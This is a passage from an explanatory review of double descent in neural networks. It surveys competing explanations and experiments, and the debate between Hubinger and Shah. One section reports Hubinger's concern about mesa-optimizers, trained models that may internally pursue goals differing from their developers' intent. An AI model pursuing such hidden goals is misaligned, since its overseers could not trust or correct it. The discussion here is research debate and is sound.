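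Their other method skips the slow part of training. They trained a ResNet18 normally up to a given epoch, then replaced its final-layer weights with weights from a formula that approximates what this layer would reach if trained to completion, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Across the epochs they chose, the resulting networks showed no double descent at label noise levels from 0 to 40%. Test error was also lower than after standard training when the labels were noisy, and about the same when they were not.

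Stephenson and Lee write that this is, "strictly speaking", a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because test error does not rise as the procedure crosses the threshold. They also argue that the hypothesis implies double descent at every noise level. Both times they overstate the hypothesis, which allows test error to fall steadily through the critical regime. But EMC does not distinguish a procedure that crosses the threshold with a large peak in test error from one that crosses it with no peak.

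Both papers report that small networks do not show the effect and that label noise makes it stronger. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute a large network's recovery to spare capacity, but Stephenson and Lee attribute it to useful features that the network learns late.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, support the learning-speed account with another linear model. They derived equations for its test error over time when one group of features is learned much faster than the other. If the slow group is so slow that the model practically never learns it, test error rises and stays high. Otherwise, the error eventually falls again. They compared the equations with ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaged over 50 seeds. In both the linear model and the ResNets, weak weight decay gave a double descent and intermediate weight decay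 gave an ordinary U-shaped curve. They attribute this to weight decay penalizing the large weights needed to learn the slow features. The match is only qualitative, since the linear model is far simpler than a ResNet.

### What networks learn late in training

*Forget Me Not* (2025) tracked which test images a network classified correctly at each stage of training. The images it began to classify correctly during the second descent were often different from those it had lost while test error was rising. This suggests that the network was learning something new as well as recovering what it had forgotten. Most of the training examples it memorized late had correct labels, which fits the idea that hard but genuine patterns take longer to learn.

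In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The largest had seven layers and trained for 100,000 epochs. For the first 100 epochs, it fitted only correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before starting to fall. The networks with three and five layers trained for a million epochs and fitted the training data about as well, but neither showed a second descent, so fitting all the noisy labels is not enough to produce one.

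A defender of EMC could reply that the smaller networks were still in the critical regime, and Kubo and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the original three patterns. But the patterns appeared in a different order as network size increased. In "Deep Double Descent", the smallest networks improved throughout training and the medium-sized ones overfitted. In Kubo and colleagues' experiments, the smallest network overfitted and the middle one showed no rise in test loss.

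Kubo and colleagues also found that the deeper layers of the two larger networks came to process correctly labelled images differently from wrongly labelled images of the same class. As the second descent began in the largest network, a single neuron in an early layer became far more active than its neighbours. They suggest that this neuron compresses the common pattern into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorize wrong labels. This explanation is close to the idea of spare capacity. So far the only evidence for it is the timing, because they did not test what happens without the neuron.

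*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable account of the second descent. It examines a network's final layer separately from the features that the earlier layers supply. As test accuracy fell, the features became worse at separating the classes. A new linear classifier trained on those features still did better than the network's own final layer, which agrees with Stephenson and Lee's finding that the final layer is responsible for much of the fall. During the recovery, however, noisy labels increasingly dominated the updates to the final layer. This is hard to reconcile with the account in *Forget Me Not*, in which useful late features mainly drive the recovery.

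When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared. They conclude that the effect comes from a non-standard way of training and warn against drawing broad lessons from it. Their warning is reasonable for experiments with 20% or 30% noise, but weaker for the smaller amounts at which Stephenson and Lee saw the effect, since real datasets also contain some wrong labels.

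### Double descent in particle physics

Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, found the effect without adding label noise. They trained transformers on 40,000 simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to predict each jet's momentum. Test loss in large models fell, rose and then fell again once the models had memorized the training data. The second descent did not go below the first minimum, so early stopping would have given the better model.

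Vigl and Heinrich also trained networks to sort simulated collisions into four classes. Large networks showed epoch-wise double descent when the classes were imbalanced, but not when they were balanced. They suggest that imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features, which would fit the learning-speed account. But the datasets also differed in size, with 7 million collisions in the imbalanced one and 800,000 in the balanced one. A larger dataset takes longer to fit, which moves the interpolation threshold. Training on imbalanced and balanced datasets of the same size would show which difference matters.

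*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* shows that early stopping also worked best for large diffusion models trained on images of faces. Longer training made the models fit the data more closely, but it pushed them towards reproducing the training images and made them worse at modelling new faces.

### Where effective model complexity still helps

EMC's main advantage is that it predicts where the peak falls, including in Nakkiran and colleagues' runs with different optimizers and learning rates. The learning-speed account does not predict the peak's location on its own. In the linear example, the chosen step sizes put the peak at step 58, and different step sizes would move it.

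The two accounts may be compatible for networks trained on noisy labels. In Kubo and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. If that order is typical, training error approaches zero at about the time the network finishes fitting the wrong labels, when those labels should also do the most damage. The peak would then fall near the threshold even if the later recovery came from slow features. The match is only approximate, because test loss in the largest network began to fall while the fit to the training data was still improving.

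Neither account has displaced the other. In October 2026, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob cited both the EMC interpretation and the theory of different learning speeds without choosing between them. The learning-speed theory is also incomplete for deep networks. In a one-layer linear model, the learning speed for each input direction depends on how much that direction varies. Olmin and Lindsten showed that with two layers, it also depends on how strongly the direction is related to the output, and double descent can arise in an additional way. They leave open what further causes might appear in deeper networks.

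## How researchers received the paper

Nakkiran and colleagues announced the paper on 5 December 2019 with a summary on OpenAI's website and a longer post on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science. They presented it as a poster at ICLR 2020, and the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published an updated version in December 2021. They left the mechanism behind double descent as an open question, and AI safety researchers began arguing about it within days of the announcement.

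### What the second descent says about training

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) on the day the paper was announced. Hubinger wanted to know why test error keeps falling after a network fits all its training data. Models that all fit the data have the same training error, so any improvement must come from inductive bias, the training procedure's built-in preference for some models over others. Hubinger built on Nakkiran et al.'s intuition that inductive bias has almost no fitting models to select from at the interpolation threshold but many past it.

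Thirteen days later, Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, drew the stronger conclusion that, if SGD roughly prefers simplicity, a larger network that fits the data is simpler than a smaller one that fits the same data. Hubinger meant simplicity in a sense closer to low Kolmogorov complexity than to a low parameter count. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and Hubinger set aside the random noise in the weights.

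This mattered to Hubinger because of mesa-optimizers, trained models that search internally for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended. One reason to expect them is that a general search procedure is a compact way to make many good decisions. Some people had told Hubinger that inductive biases would stop mattering as models and datasets grew. If larger networks are simpler, the preference for compact solutions still matters at scale, and so does the argument about mesa-optimizers.

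Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had not believed that double descent was real. Shah explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that in Belkin and colleagues' experiments the learning method itself changed at the threshold. For example, their networks stopped inheriting weights from smaller networks there. At the threshold, networks with inherited weights classified about 80% of test images correctly, against about 85% for networks trained from scratch, so the inheritance had probably exaggerated the peak. The experiments in "Deep Double Descent" changed Shah's mind. Shah still doubted that the effect was common in practice, because most of the results needed label noise and the ResNets were narrower than usual. (The widest ones in the main experiments were the standard size.)

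Shah also rejected the proposed explanation, arguing that whatever leads training to good models operates throughout training, so it should help at the threshold too. Hubinger replied that training selects models almost entirely by how well they fit the data, and that its other biases only decide between models that fit equally well. He argued that there are few such ties at the threshold, so these biases have little effect there.

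An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose that five of 100 training labels are wrong, and training can choose between three models.

| Model | Labels missed | Complexity | Which networks can represent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the true pattern | 5 | 10 | Small and large |
| B: fits every label in a convoluted way | 0 | 60 | Small and large |
| C: fits every label more simply | 0 | 40 | Large only |

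If simplicity is only a tiebreaker, a small network ends up with B and a large one with C, so the larger network does better. If training instead minimizes complexity plus 5 points for each missed label, A scores 35, C scores 40 and B scores 60. Both networks then end up with A and there is no peak, as Shah expected. But if each missed label adds 20 points, A scores 110 and the networks end up with B and C again, even though simplicity is more than a tiebreaker. Hubinger's account therefore works without a strict tiebreaker as long as training puts much more weight on fit than on simplicity, which is close to how Hubinger described current machine learning.

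Shah answered that developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which acts from the first step of training. Shah acknowledged that some of the experiments used no such penalty, but asked how any other bias in training could have no effect until the threshold. The main experiments had no such penalty, so the point about penalties does not apply to them, but the question about SGD's own biases remains.

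Shah offered a partial explanation of double descent, in which each training example rules out one direction in which the weights could move without raising training error. When there are as many examples as parameters, no such direction is left. Adding parameters creates new ones, and the model can become simpler along them while still fitting the data. This could explain why model size and dataset size matter, but Shah thought it worked poorly for training time, because a network would have to memorize the noise in one way and then, with further training, switch to a less harmful way.

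Shah ruled out one version of that explanation, in which a network first fits the data and weight decay alone then improves it. Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor c, slightly below 1. In a plain network with d layers, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and no constant terms, this multiplies every output by c^d. The class with the highest output stays the same, so test error cannot change. This argument doesn't apply to the later work on features learned at different speeds, where the recovery comes from learning something new.

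### Objections to "larger models are simpler"

In the comments on Hubinger's follow-up, John Maxwell pointed out that "simple" can mean either smooth or having a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimizers depends on SGD favouring short descriptions. If it favours smooth functions instead, double descent is little evidence about whether networks will learn to search. This is a serious gap in the argument, since the simplest explanation of the second descent, in linear models, is based on small weights and smoothness.

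A commenter called samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than necessary. With early stopping, samsamoa wrote, performance always improves with more data and bigger models. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the same thing, although their ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 still had a peak with early stopping. Hubinger accepted the point about early stopping but maintained that double descent helps explain why bigger models are better, namely that they have better inductive biases as well as more capacity. Samsamoa thought both factors improve performance smoothly at every size, with no sharp change between regimes.

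Shah thought the question might not matter for powerful AI systems, because they would train on so much data that they would be severely under-parameterized. Even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, underfitted its data. Shah argued that humans are also under-parameterized and should still count as mesa-optimizers, so the case for expecting mesa-optimizers should not rest on double descent. Hubinger later limited the firm claim to models that fully fit the same dataset, but still suspected that larger models are generally better at finding simple solutions.

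After Yang and colleagues published their measurements of bias and variance in 2020, Shah adopted their explanation that the peak comes from variance rising and then falling. Shah found it more plausible than the other explanations and guessed that Hubinger's arguments would no longer work if rewritten to use it. That guess may be too pessimistic, because Yang and colleagues did not explain why variance falls in large networks, and a growing preference for simple solutions is one possible reason.

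### Other ways to measure complexity

If Hubinger is right that larger networks learn simpler functions, then as parameter count increases along a double descent plot, the learned functions first become more complex and then somewhat simpler. This makes it unclear what the horizontal axis should measure.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, measured this with a quantity called effective parameters. It applies to any model whose prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x):

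effective parameters = n × average over inputs of [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²]

A model that always predicts the mean label gives each label a weight of 1/n and has one effective parameter, while a model that copies the label of the nearest training example has n effective parameters. The number can also be far higher than n on new inputs. The two-point regression from the experiments on data, which fits both of its noisy labels exactly, has two effective parameters on its training points, but on new inputs its squared weights add up to 11 on average, which gives 22.

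Neural networks don't normally combine labels in this way. Jeffares and colleagues therefore approximated the effect of each training update as a small linear change and added up the changes. With squared error as the loss, the total is a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the starting weights. The approximation is close when the learning rate is small, but it probably requires too much computation for very large networks.

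They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, test error fell, rose, then fell again. The number of effective parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on test images once the networks passed the interpolation threshold. By this measure, the larger networks behaved more simply on new images.

Allerbo and Schön object that the measure nearly restates test error. In the two-point regression, independent label errors with variance σ² add 11σ² to the expected test error, and the number of effective parameters on new inputs, divided by n, is also 11. When the test-time measure falls, the test error due to label noise therefore falls too, almost by definition. The measure is still useful because Jeffares and colleagues can compute it without test labels. But EMC locates the peak, whereas effective parameters describe how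 a trained model's sensitivity to its labels changes on either side of the peak.

Allerbo and Schön's own measure comes from a model's features. For a neural network, these are the numbers that say how much the output for a given input would change if each weight changed slightly. The measure is

1 − average of cos²(angle between the features of two inputs)

The model's complexity is 0 when all inputs have the same features, because it can then only give them all the same output. Its complexity is 1 when the features are at right angles to each other, because it can then adjust its output for one input without affecting the others. Since features change during training, Allerbo and Schön average the measure over all training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more.

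When they plotted test error against this measure, double descent disappeared for their CIFAR-10 networks, because measured complexity eventually fell as the networks widened. It also disappeared for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, but remained for random-feature models and random forests.

Allerbo and Schön present their measure as a practical alternative to EMC. Like EMC, it depends on the whole training procedure, but it requires much less computation. However, it cannot serve EMC's main purpose, which is to predict where test error should peak. The measure is designed to be independent of the number of training samples, n, for most models, so there is no natural point at which it equals n.

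### Wilson's case that the effect is not mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that researchers have no need of a new theory. Wilson points to the effect's long history and its appearance in linear models, and maintains that long-standing theory accounts for it. One of the results he relies on is a bound on test error. Before seeing the data, assign every possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

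test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where test error means the expected error on new examples. A natural choice is to give a model that takes K bits to describe a weight of 2^(−K). With 50,000 training samples and δ = 0.05, a model with zero training error and a 4,000-bit description then has a test error of at most about 17%. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the limit drops to about 8%. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

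The bound in Wilson's argument depends on how compressible the trained model is, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure the capacity of a whole class of models to fit noise. His bound therefore allows test error to fall past the interpolation threshold if larger networks end up more compressible.

Wilson reports how effective dimensionality changes with network width. This measure roughly counts the directions in which changing the weights would sharply raise the loss. In ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100, it rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell together with test loss. Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions, which tolerate changes to the weights, make up a growing share of the possible solutions as networks grow, so training finds them more easily. SGD may not be essential. Wilson cites experiments in which training on the full dataset at once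 worked nearly as well, and others in which randomly guessing weights until some fitted the data gave competitive results.

This supports Hubinger's claim that larger networks can be simpler, although it attributes much of the preference for simplicity to the network itself and less to SGD. But Wilson also calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Existing theory shows that a compressible model with low training error will do well on new data, but it does not show that widening a network will produce such a model, which is the part of double descent that surprised people.

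Widening a model does not always help either. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman found in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that with label noise, test loss can rise again at large widths, which they call a final ascent. Wilson's account and EMC are best seen as complementary, because compressibility may explain why error falls beyond the threshold, while EMC specifies where the threshold is.

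### The proposed link to grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples, and generalizes only much later. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that both effects occur when a network learns a pattern that generalizes badly before a slower one that generalizes well. In double descent, the network learns a useful rule of thumb before either of these, which produces the initial fall in test error. They predicted that grokking should also occur as model size increases, and found this in small transformers trained on division modulo 97. The effects of weight decay are hard to reconcile with the proposal, because it can stop a network from learning slow features in double descent but speeds up generalization in grokking. Davies and colleagues speculated that in grokking it mainly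 hinders memorization. Jeffares and colleagues later found that effective parameters on training and test data diverge in both phenomena, which is consistent with a common cause but does not establish one. EMC cannot explain grokking on its own, because the network passes the interpolation threshold long before its test error improves.

### Relevance to language models

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) class double descent as an edge case, an effect that challenges intuition but rarely causes problems for people who build models. They note that it generally does not appear in the main studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale, and suggest that regularization, including early stopping and the implicit effects of SGD, may explain its absence. Consistent with this, Henighan and colleagues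 found that double descent in their tiny networks was strongest when weight decay was low.

Shah's expectation about under-parameterized systems suggests another likely reason these studies found no peak. Developers have usually trained large language models on so much text that the models see most of it only once or a few times and never come close to fitting it all. According to the EMC hypothesis, such models are well below the threshold, where a larger model should do better. The hypothesis therefore predicts no peak in these studies, but they don't test it near the threshold, where its predictions are most distinctive.

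In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on mostly unique text, with a small fraction repeated many times. Test loss could rise midway through training and then fall again. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of all training tokens, made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million. They suspected that the damage is greatest when a model can just about memorize the repeated text and uses much of its capacity to do so. This closely resembles the critical regime, with the repeated text acting as a small training set with its own threshold. But the definition of EMC assumes that all samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't directly cover this case.

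The question has become more practical as developers run short of new text and consider training on the same data many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues made larger models perform better again by tuning weight decay, so the results so far favour careful tuning over avoiding large models. Without such tuning, a developer who repeats data cannot count on a larger model to reverse a rise in test loss, because Fraij and Dauncey's language models had no pronounced second descent.

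Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on double descent with prompting Heckel and Yilmaz's method of setting different learning rates for different layers, and with contributing to a wider rethinking of memorization and the bias-variance trade-off. They object to explanations that apply only to the curve itself. They want researchers to use such effects to test broad theories of how networks learn, and to ask whether an explanation would help anyone train a better model. EMC does fairly well by the first standard, since it makes one prediction about model size, data and training time together, but less well by the second, because developers can usually avoid the peak with early stopping or tuned regularization without calculating EMC.
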